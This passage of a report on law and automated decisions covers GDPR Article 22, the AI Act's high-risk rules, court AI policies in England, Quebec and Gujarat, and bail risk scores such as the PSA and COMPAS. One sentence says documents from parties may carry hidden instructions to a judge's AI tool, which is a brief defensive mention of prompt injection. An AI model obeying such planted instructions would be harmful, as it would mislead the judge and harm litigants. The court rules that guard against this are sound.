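Refusing a benefit is clearly significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the article applies only if the decision was "solely" automated. Read literally, that word would let an agency avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018. Under their guidelines, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

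Article 22 allows an automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefit agency will normally need an authorising law, because a claimant with no other income is hardly free to refuse consent.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the reach of Article 22 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, the agency explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

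The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

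Although the case was about private contracts, the reasoning seems to fit a public agency that buys a score and nearly always follows it. It would probably also have applied to the Polish jobseeker categories wherever managers forbade advisers to change them. The ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much. If officers follow a score in 95 cases out of 100, they may be deferring to it, or the score may be right in those 95 cases. To tell which, someone would have to look at what the officers did when the score conflicted with other evidence in the file.

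A practical weakness of any test of human involvement is that the claimant sees a letter with an official's name on it but can't tell whether the official spent an hour on the file or four seconds. The AI Act's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the official did.

The 2026 omnibus left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. The EU's amended AI Act does not affect the GDPR, except through provisions on using sensitive data to correct bias and on processing personal data in supervised test environments. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which they are allowed, and would clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. The exception for decisions authorised by law, which matters most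 to benefit agencies, would remain.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't specify how much time or information the human needs, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

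This puts into statute roughly what European regulators had already said about token reviews. The larger change is that the law now generally permits automated decisions, which it previously prohibited unless an exception applied. In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. A British agency therefore has more freedom to automate decisions about a benefit that depends only on income than about one that depends on disability.

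An EU agency and a British one could use the same fraud model in the same way and have quite different duties. If investigators genuinely examine every flag, the British rules on automated decisions probably won't apply to the outcome, although the rest of data protection law will. The EU agency's system will also be classed as high-risk. A British claimant's protection therefore depends much more on whether the investigation was genuine.

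### One summariser, two workplaces

Suppose a company sells a tool that condenses long documents into a page. A benefit agency uses it on medical reports before an officer decides whether the claimant qualifies for a healthcare benefit, and a court uses it on hearing transcripts before a judge decides the case.

The agency's use is on the list under point 5(a) because the summary helps an officer evaluate eligibility. The European Commission exempts this tool under the filter as narrow and preparatory, because it only summarises the reports and the officer must review the relevant information in them before deciding. Profiling could still defeat the exemption. The tool evaluates nothing if it only repeats a doctor's finding that the claimant cannot lift her arm, but if it adds that she will probably be fit for work in six months, it has made a prediction about her health and the system is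 high-risk. The exemption also fails if the agency feeds the summaries into a model that scores eligibility, because the two then form one system.

The Commission treats court transcription alone as outside point 8(a), even though a transcript becomes part of the file and mistakes in it can affect someone's rights. It warns that the conclusion "could be different" if AI also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. It does not call every such summary high-risk. But a tool that selects key arguments determines what is relevant, much like one that labels documents "useful", so it would probably not pass the filter.

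There is a reasonable case for treating the court more strictly. The parties to a hearing disagree, and working out which of their arguments matter is a large part of the judge's job. If the summary leaves out the defendant's best point, the judgment may never answer it. A medical report, by contrast, is usually one doctor's account and already includes the doctor's conclusion.

However, benefit claims often involve several reports, and doctors disagree too. One may write that a claimant can walk 200 metres, and another that she can do so only on a good day and then needs to rest. If a summary mentions only the distance, she could lose the benefit. The officer was not at the examination and may never notice the omission. A judge has usually attended the hearing, and the lawyers on both sides are likely to complain if the summary omits something. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises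 an interview between an officer and a claimant because the officer was present and can correct the summary. By that reasoning, a tool that summarises a hearing for a judge looks safer than one that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer.

The exemption for medical reports therefore depends heavily on the officer reading the reports themselves. If she reads them properly, the summary does little harm but also saves little time, as Satterthwaite observed about judges who verify AI output. The reason for the exemption no longer applies if she doesn't, but the provider will have made its assessment long before, assuming she would read them.

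The different results are justified if the court's tool selects arguments while the agency's only shortens text, but not simply because one user is a judge and the other an official. Every summary leaves something out, so it would be more consistent to treat a summariser as high-risk in both places when the documents it summarises are the main evidence on a disputed point, and to exempt it in both when they are background.

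Data protection law is unlikely to fill the gap, because an officer who reads only the summary still weighs some information and makes a choice. SCHUFA concerned a score that almost determined the outcome, which a summary seldom does. A claimant who loses her benefit because the summary omitted a sentence may therefore find that the tool was exempt under the AI Act and that the decision was human under the GDPR. She would have to rely on an ordinary appeal and on somebody noticing the omission.

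### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote in June, records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

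The guidelines are also behind schedule. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and later extended the consultation to 23 July. In September its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described them as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, says the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Regulators will probably still use the guidelines as a starting point, so a provider that disagrees with an example will need to document good reasons. The examples could also change, and the one on medical summaries is worth re-examining.

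If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the new start date, the requirements generally apply only once its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. An agency that introduces an eligibility model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Article 22 has no grace period and already applies to any decision the agency leaves to the model.

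## Tasks that courts reserve to the judge

Courts in the EU won't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements before December 2027, and the Act does not govern courts in England, Canada or India. Yet 44% of the judicial staff UNESCO surveyed already used AI tools, and only 9% had any training in them, according to a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*.

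Courts have responded by writing their own rules, which typically list the tasks AI may help with and the tasks reserved to the judge, and hold the judge personally answerable for everything she signs. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary in England and Wales, described the division to a parliamentary committee as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", as reported in Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Courts mostly agree on which tasks belong to the judge, but they disagree a good deal about which tasks AI may help with.

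### Three lists compared

In England and Wales, AI tools may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to the October 2026 position statement, as reported by Scottish Legal News. Guidance from a year earlier, which remains in force, lists tasks for which AI is potentially useful and tasks for which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary does not recommend it.

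Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced joint guidelines on generative AI in September 2026. The full text is the Superior Court's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* ("Guidelines on judges' use of generative artificial intelligence"). The guidelines are recommendations, and the courts say they do not encourage judges to adopt AI.

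The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat released a stricter policy on 4 April 2026. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) reported it the same day. The policy binds judges and staff in the High Court and the district courts below it. TaxGuru, which reproduces the policy, notes that only Kerala's High Court had formalised one earlier, in July 2025.

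| Task | England and Wales | Quebec | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding law | Not recommended for new material; acceptable as a reminder of known law | Only locating information in a specific document given to the tool | Allowed, if the judge checks results against recognised law reports |
| Translation | No specific rule in the guidance | The judge's own texts, but not draft judgments | Allowed, if a qualified translator or competent judge verifies it |
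| Transcription | In pilots | Not recommended until the courts have evaluated a tool | Allowed for hearings, if the judge certifies the transcript |
| Summary | Allowed, but the judge must read the underlying documents | Allowed if strictly descriptive | Banned for testimony; for other documents, the user must read the original |
| Drafting reasons | No express ban in the guidance, but AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Not recommended, except for purely descriptive passages | Outlines and language edits allowed; composing a judgment banned |
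| Weighing evidence | Reserved to the judge | Reserved to the judge | Reserved to the judge, including sorting the evidence |
| Outcome | Reserved to the judge | Reserved to the judge | Reserved to the judge |

UNESCO's guidelines of December 2025 are more general. They contain 15 principles, including transparency, auditability and human oversight, and recommendations for court organisations and individual judges. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes the guidelines as a benchmark for national and regional standards. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted its own *Guidelines on the use of generative artificial intelligence for courts* (2025) in the same month.

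The courts in the table disagree most sharply over legal research. English judges are advised not to use AI to find law they couldn't recognise as correct. In Gujarat, research is one of the main permitted uses, and a judge may have AI find precedents and extract the legal principle that decided an earlier case. Gujarat relies on the judge to look up each result afterwards. That seems workable for catching invented cases, since anyone with a legal database can discover that a case does not exist. It is less useful when the tool misses a decisive case.

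Some of the courts' reasons for these limits will last longer than others. The English judiciary advised against using public chatbots for legal analysis because it did not find their reasoning convincing in October 2025. That objection weakens as models improve. Quebec's courts have no secure, approved tool of their own, which partly explains why they tell judges not to give draft judgments to AI even for proofreading. Buying a suitable tool could remove that obstacle. But Quebec's courts also argue that AI has no conscience and is accountable to nobody, an objection that would still apply to a better model.

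### Where the lists break down

The Gujarat policy shows how hard it is to write such a list consistently. A judge may use AI to produce "a structural outline or framework for a judgment" and to improve the language and structure of a draft. But the policy's absolute prohibitions, which override the rest of it, include "judgment preparation", and outlining a judgment looks very much like preparing one. The policy also permits AI for "statutory interpretation" as part of research but forbids using it, directly or indirectly, for any aspect of applying the law.

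A sensible judge could probably reconcile these clauses by asking whether the substance is still hers. But the High Court treats any violation as misconduct, and a judge who risks disciplinary proceedings needs to know in advance which clause applies. She also can't enter details of a pending case into a public chatbot, so she can use AI to polish a draft only if the High Court approves a private tool.

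Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal has since said that the aim is to protect public trust, not to prohibit AI, according to LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026). A cautious judge reading the prohibitions might still decide not to use AI.

Quebec's courts tried to divide these tasks on a more principled basis. They allow AI to help only with descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way the judge can check against the source. The judge must handle normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

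Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, agrees that judging should stay human but thinks Quebec's guidelines on judges' use of AI are unworkable. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he complains that the courts give judges a list of prohibitions with little usable advice. He also argues that forbidding AI to judge what matters when it summarizes wastes its ability to point out inconsistencies. Judges may not give an AI tool confidential information or their notes on a current case, and they must first vet any document from the parties because it could contain hidden instructions to the software. Shniger asks what that leaves, and the courts partly concede the point by noting in their own checklist that very little material about a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

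He is right about short summaries, because a tool that leaves anything out makes a normative selection, regardless of what the judge typed in. The distinction works better for another use that Quebec allows, building a chronology from facts the judge has already selected, because the software only puts those facts in order.

It is less clear whether judges should avoid using AI to find inconsistencies in testimony. Suppose a tool reports that a witness gave one date in a statement and another in court. The judge can check both passages in a minute and decide whether the difference matters. Quebec's checklist nevertheless advises against asking AI to evaluate coherence. The worry is presumably that a judge who reads a list of one witness's slips before thinking about the evidence will start out doubting that witness. If so, it would be enough for the judge to use the tool only after forming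 a provisional view.

### Software that drafts the ruling

Some institutions would let software write much more. Ultima Ratio is an online arbitration court for commercial disputes, run under the Polish notaries' association. Kiejnich-Kruk (2026), in *The AI Act*, describes a tool in development there that would turn the parties' statements into data, group similar cases, predict the most likely outcome and draft an award with reasons. It would also show the arbitrator how similar cases ended and offer excerpts from the reasoning in other awards. A human arbitrator would still issue the award.

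Arbitrators are not state judges, and the parties to a commercial arbitration have normally agreed to it. But a busy court might want to copy the design, because it saves work at every stage. It also gives the arbitrator a predicted result, a text that justifies it and precedents chosen by the same system, so if she begins to doubt the result, everything on her screen supports it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool like this would clearly fall within point 8(a) of the AI Act's high-risk list.

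Quebec tested AI drafting of judgments before its courts advised against it. The Superior Court issued its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) in September. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reports that in October the court approved a pilot that let about 20 judges use AI in a closed test environment for research, translation and draft judgments. The court excluded decision-making and deliberation.

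Less than a year later the same court joined the other three in recommending that judges not use AI to write any part of their analysis or orders. The joint guidelines do not mention the pilot. The courts wrote them particularly for judges who have no approved tool, so a closed test may be a separate matter. The courts may also have become more cautious after a Quebec judgment turned out to cite cases that did not exist.

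In England and Wales, judges use AI on judgments mainly after they have written them. Sir Colin Birss explained in April 2026 that a judge first prepares a judgment in the normal way, and an AI tool then suggests changes to anonymise it, which the judge can accept or reject. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that anonymisation is particularly needed in family cases. A mistake could still expose a child's identity, but the tool cannot affect the outcome of the case.

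### Whether a judge who edits a draft has decided

A judge might read a complete AI draft, change a few paragraphs and sign it. The best-known argument that she can still be the one deciding is Birss's account of his own experiment in 2023. Legal Cheek reports him saying that he took full personal responsibility for the text and wasn't trying to give that responsibility to anyone else. On this view, a ruling belongs to the judge, whoever wrote it, because she could have rejected the draft and chose to adopt it. Judges in many countries sign rulings that clerks have drafted, and nobody thinks the clerk decided the case.

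The High Court of Gujarat, by contrast, bans AI from composing a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". Quebec's chief justices go nearly as far, saying in the press release on their guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), that generative AI cannot do even part of the judging.

A good reason for this view is that a judge often finds out whether her conclusion is right by trying to explain it in writing. If she believes the builder but can't write a convincing paragraph explaining why the homeowner's photographs don't matter, she may change her mind. A language model will write that paragraph easily, so she loses that warning. The comparison with clerks is also weaker than it looks. A judge can ask a clerk why the draft leaves out the photographs and get an account from someone who read the file, whereas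 a chatbot's answer may be a justification produced on the spot.

Another problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when trying to judge independently. To counter it, Quebec's courts suggest in an optional checklist attached to their guidelines that a judge form her own analysis before consulting the tool, keep a record of that analysis, and avoid using the tool's text as the starting point for her reasons.

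Birss already knew the answer when he turned to ChatGPT, so he had done what Quebec's checklist asks, at least for that passage. The most important question seems to be whether the judge reached a view before she saw the draft. If she decided the case and noted her reasons before asking software to write them up, she made the decision herself, although she should still check that the software hasn't added other reasons. If she first learned about the case from a finished draft, she may still have decided it herself, but neither she nor anyone else can easily tell.

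Having the tool draft before the judge analyses the case saves far more time than having the judge go first. Nevada's plan for faster unemployment benefit rulings depended on the referee not doing the analysis first. Courts that adopt drafting tools to clear a backlog will be under pressure to let the tool draft first, because that leaves the judge the least to do. A court could guard against this by making the tool withhold its draft until the judge has entered her provisional findings. This would save less time, and she could enter perfunctory findings, but the court would at least have a record to compare with the final text.

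### Invented cases in judges' own rulings

Courts first worried about lawyers filing AI-generated citations to cases that didn't exist, but fake citations have since appeared in rulings too. In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec decision cited non-existent case law, raising the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. Global News says the episode created a sense of urgency among judges already working on rules, and the joint guidelines followed within six months.

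An Indian trial court issued an order that cited fake AI-generated judgments. The Supreme Court objected on 27 February 2026, saying that a decision based on such judgments "is not an error in the decision-making" but would amount to misconduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. When a judge makes an ordinary error, an appeal court corrects the ruling and normally leaves the judge alone, because judges who feared punishment for honest mistakes could not decide freely. By calling the use of fake citations misconduct, the Supreme Court removed that protection for such rulings. Gujarat's policy, released five weeks later, expressly rules out AI use as a defence to a finding of error, misconduct or negligence.

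Two cases can't show how often judges make this mistake, but they do show the limits of a rule that relies on judges to check themselves. In both cases, the judge's own review did not stop the ruling from going out. A newspaper brought the problem to public attention in Quebec, and the Supreme Court condemned it in India. Judges were responsible for the accuracy of their citations long before chatbots existed, and telling them so again does not give them more time or a better means of checking.

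Invented citations are also about the easiest AI error to catch. The losing side has a strong reason to look up the cases cited against it, and one search is enough to show whether a case exists. No similar search will reveal that a summary omits a witness's best point. The failures that have become public are therefore probably a poor guide to the rest, which would include most errors of omission and emphasis.

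Courts could check citations fairly cheaply with a program that compares every case cited in a draft judgment with an official database before the judge releases it. The program wouldn't need generative AI. Gujarat requires its judges to verify AI-generated citations, and Quebec's courts tell judges to return to the original decision, but neither requires an automatic check before judges release a judgment.

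Another weakness is that the judge may not know there is AI output to check, because law clerks and assistants do much of the research in many courts. When Canadian Lawyer surveyed Canada's courts in 2026, only three said they had rules on how clerks could use generative AI. English judges are advised to discuss AI with their staff and make sure that staff use it properly. Gujarat has the clearest rule. Assistants there must tell the judge about any AI-assisted output, and anyone who uses AI for a research note or case briefing must record that in the file.

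English judges, by contrast, generally have no duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Quebec's checklist asks the judge to consider whether her use of AI would survive a "hypothetical" disclosure, which implies that she usually won't disclose it. Keeping deliberations private is reasonable because judges need to be able to try out an idea and abandon it. But if nobody records which tool a judge or her clerk used, an appeal court that suspects a problem can examine only the finished judgment.

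### Why judges write their own rules

Courts have generally written their own AI policies, mainly because a government that could tell judges which software to use, and how, could influence their decisions without mentioning a case. The government is also a party to many cases, including nearly every criminal prosecution. Gujarat's High Court relied on Articles 225 and 227 of India's constitution, which deal with its jurisdiction and its supervision of lower courts. The four heads of Quebec's courts signed the province's guidelines. The High Court of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a policy for its own justices and staff.

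Four American judges and the law professor Maura Grossman published a guide to generative AI in August 2026 that starts from the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026). This approach applies existing professional duties, such as impartiality and competence, to the use of AI and requires no new legislation.

Self-regulation may not protect judges from the influence of software companies, even though it protects them from ministers. Kiejnich-Kruk notes that an AI analysis can reflect the design choices of the private firm that built the system, as well as factors that should play no part in a judicial decision. A judge who would report a minister for phoning her about a case may not notice that a vendor has set its summariser to shorten repetitive testimony, which matters because frightened witnesses sometimes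 repeat a point to insist on it.

Judges write these rules, follow them and usually decide whether a colleague has broken them. The public has little say, with some exceptions. Canada's Federal Court told Canadian Lawyer in a survey that it would not use AI or automated tools to make rulings without first consulting the public. Directions from India's Supreme Court and any policy the legislature makes override Gujarat's policy.

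### Overseeing the tool as well as the case

Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, courts in the EU that use covered systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The obvious candidates are the judges who use the systems. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines what would happen if each judge reviewed every output and chose whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Banks concludes that the job is too big for these judges alone, after considering their professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases. The article proposes a different way to involve judges, meant to satisfy the Act while protecting judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

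The job would be too big for a judge because she sees one output at a time, in the case in front of her. Suppose a summariser shortens the evidence of witnesses who speak through an interpreter more than that of other witnesses. Each summary might look acceptable, and someone would have to compare several hundred to see the pattern. Judges are trained to decide each case on its own evidence, which is nearly the opposite of looking for patterns across cases. Their independence also makes it awkward for one judge to monitor how often another follows the software.

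Kiejnich-Kruk reads the Act in a similar way. On this reading, supervisors control the system's operation and don't have to correct each result as it appears. They need to know how such systems go wrong, and courts should rotate them, because people who watch an automated system for long periods get tired and begin to assume that it can't fail. Kiejnich-Kruk also recommends regular audits of whether the supervision is working.

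The English steering group is an example of judges being involved at this level. Before any new product or use goes ahead, the group assesses the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues. Approved tools must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. Pilots have also tested how reliable the outputs are and how much human checking they need. Findings like these could help a judge more than a general instruction to verify everything. For example, if she knew that a tool's chronologies were nearly always right about dates but often confused people with the same surname, she could focus on checking the names.

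The group is meant to receive concerns, but it can act on them only if judges take the time to report errors they have already fixed in their own cases.

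## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Courts in England, Quebec and Gujarat tell judges not to let AI weigh the evidence or choose the outcome. But in dozens of American jurisdictions, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial first see a statistical forecast of the defendant's behavior. The forecast only supports the judge's decision, but that decision directly affects the defendant's liberty, since a defendant who can't pay bail waits in jail for a trial that may end in acquittal.

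### From an arrest record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used instrument developed with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. It estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. The table gives the points for each factor, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A felony is a serious crime and a misdemeanour is a less serious one.

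| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 for any misdemeanour, 1 for any felony | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 for twice or more | 1, or 2 for twice or more | – |
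| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing from last year. The PSA gives him 4 points for risk of missing court, 7 for risk of a new arrest and 2 for risk of a new violent arrest. It converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, on which he scores 4 and 5. It converts the third to a yes-or-no "violence flag", which he does not get because it requires at least 4 points.

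His lawyer can redo this sum on paper and see that the pending charge matters most. It adds 3 points to his total for a new arrest, while a felony conviction would add 1. Without the pending charge, his score on that scale would fall from 5 to 3. The lawyer can point out to the judge that nobody has proved the charge yet, though a pending charge may well predict arrests.

Local officials write a table, the Release Conditions Matrix, that turns the scores into a recommendation by matching each pair of scores to a level of release. The lowest level might involve only reminders of court dates, and a higher one monthly check-ins. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves out both detention and cash bail, though some places have used tables that recommend cash bail. This step is the least statistical because, although data can show how often people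 with a score of 5 get arrested again, officials have to decide how much supervision that justifies.

The judge then considers the scores alongside the seriousness of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and the defendant's work, family and housing. A defendant with no record will score low even if charged with a very serious violent offence, so many jurisdictions advise judges to consider stricter conditions in such cases. But Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends limiting exceptions, because too many would make decisions inconsistent again.

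Legislators sometimes want to change the factors that risk scores use. A New Jersey bill introduced in January 2026 would make the state's pretrial assessment count firearm charges, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Before changing the scoring, the state could test on past cases whether counting these charges improves the forecast.

### Loomis and the secret score

Defendants have much less information for challenging a risk score when the scoring method is secret. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison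 and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS scores at his sentencing violated his right to due process. He could not check the scores' accuracy, because COMPAS's developer treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of people like him, although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

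In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, within limits. Judges may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether an offender can safely serve a sentence in the community, or under what conditions. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the decisive factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The trial judge in *Loomis* had done so, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

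The court also required any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to include written warnings. The report must warn the judge that the company has kept its method secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. It must also warn that some studies raise the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The court accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. This is also true of the PSA, and Multnomah County, Oregon, explains in its 2026 validation of that tool that a score is not the actual probability that one person will miss court.

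A judge can't do much with the warnings. Suppose a Black defendant gets a score of 8 out of 10. The judge knows the score may be too high, but she can't tell whether to treat it as a 7, a 4 or an 8. She might ignore it, in which case the report need not include it, or she might give it some vague weight. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into COMPAS, and the court relied on this. But correct inputs still produce a bad score if COMPAS weights them wrongly. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked.

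The limits on how judges may use risk scores are also hard to apply, since a judge who decides that an offender can't safely be supervised in the community has nearly decided to imprison him.

Most risk assessment algorithms are proprietary, according to *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice*, but they don't have to be. The PSA's points are published. A defendant also needs to know how people with his score behaved, and courts can commission studies to find out. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) is a validation study of the PSA across New Mexico's judicial districts, conducted for the state's court administration.

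### The Dane County trial

Even an accurate score might not improve a judge's decisions. In an early experiment, Green and Chen (2019) had lay people predict how defendants would behave and gave some of them an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, reports that participants with the advice predicted better than those without it, but much worse than the algorithm. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but affected the two groups differently when the defendants were high risk. The participants heard no lawyers and their predictions did not affect anyone's freedom, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges.

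A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in real bail hearings. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the PSA's scores and its recommendation, which in Dane County could be cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, using interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases.

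Researchers had to find a way to count wrong decisions. If a judge releases someone who then misses court or gets arrested, the mistake is visible. If she demands cash from someone who would have returned to court and avoided arrest without it, nobody sees the mistake, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released on a signature alone. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this "selective labels problem" as a consequence of collecting data under the system one wants to improve.

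Randomisation solves part of the problem. It makes the two groups alike on average, so each should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose that share is 75 in 100. If the judge releases 60 of them without the score and 62 with it, she has unnecessarily demanded cash from 15 and 13. The researchers never learn the 75, but they don't need it, because the unknown share cancels out when they subtract:

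*change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct releases)*

Adding the change in visible mistakes gives the change in the overall error rate. This works only if the score affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision, so defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the score.

The next table shows what the judge did, as shares of all cases in each group.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
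|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases. But the overall share of defendants who had to post cash barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

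No one in the trial had bail decided by the score alone, but the researchers could estimate a range for how well such decisions would have turned out. The comparison between the judge and the PSA depends only on cases where the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation, since matching decisions have the same outcome. When the judge released someone against the recommendation, the researchers could see how that person behaved, but when the judge required cash bail from someone the PSA recommended releasing without it, they had to allow for both good and bad behaviour because they couldn't observe what that person would have done.

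Even with that uncertainty, relying on the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, especially for non-white defendants. The PSA was not clearly better at avoiding mistaken releases. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given only the PSA's inputs. That result is weak evidence of how a newer model would do with the whole file.

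Whether the judge's decisions are preferable overall to the PSA alone depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. The evidence favours the judge if the unnecessary demand is at least 0.35 times as bad when the outcome is a new violent arrest, or at least 1.63 times as bad when it is a missed hearing. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the PSA alone.

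### The same tool in Utah

The measure used in Dane County has a weakness because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have misbehaved if released without it, even if requiring cash would not change the defendant's behavior. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that sound studies have not shown that cash conditions improve court attendance or public safety, and that reminders raise attendance rates by roughly 30% to 50%.

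A second trial has led to a better measure. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied 9,855 cases from four Utah counties and considered what would happen under each decision. Some defendants would not be arrested again under either decision, and others would be arrested again under both. Among the rest, cash bail prevents a new arrest for some and causes one for others, which might happen if a few weeks in jail cost someone a job.

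The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA recommended, whereas those in Dane County were more lenient. The Utah judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had not seen the PSA, and 23.6% when they had. They required cash bail against the PSA's advice in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen that advice, and in 46.1% when they had. Whether seeing the PSA improved their decisions depends on how one weighs the harms. The more harmful one considers cash bail itself, the more the results favour showing judges the PSA.

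Much of the difference probably comes from local practice. Each place writes its own table of recommendations, and the Utah judges decided from documents, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. There is therefore no general answer to whether the PSA makes judges more lenient, and a court considering it would learn more from running its own trial of the tool.

### What judges do with a recommendation

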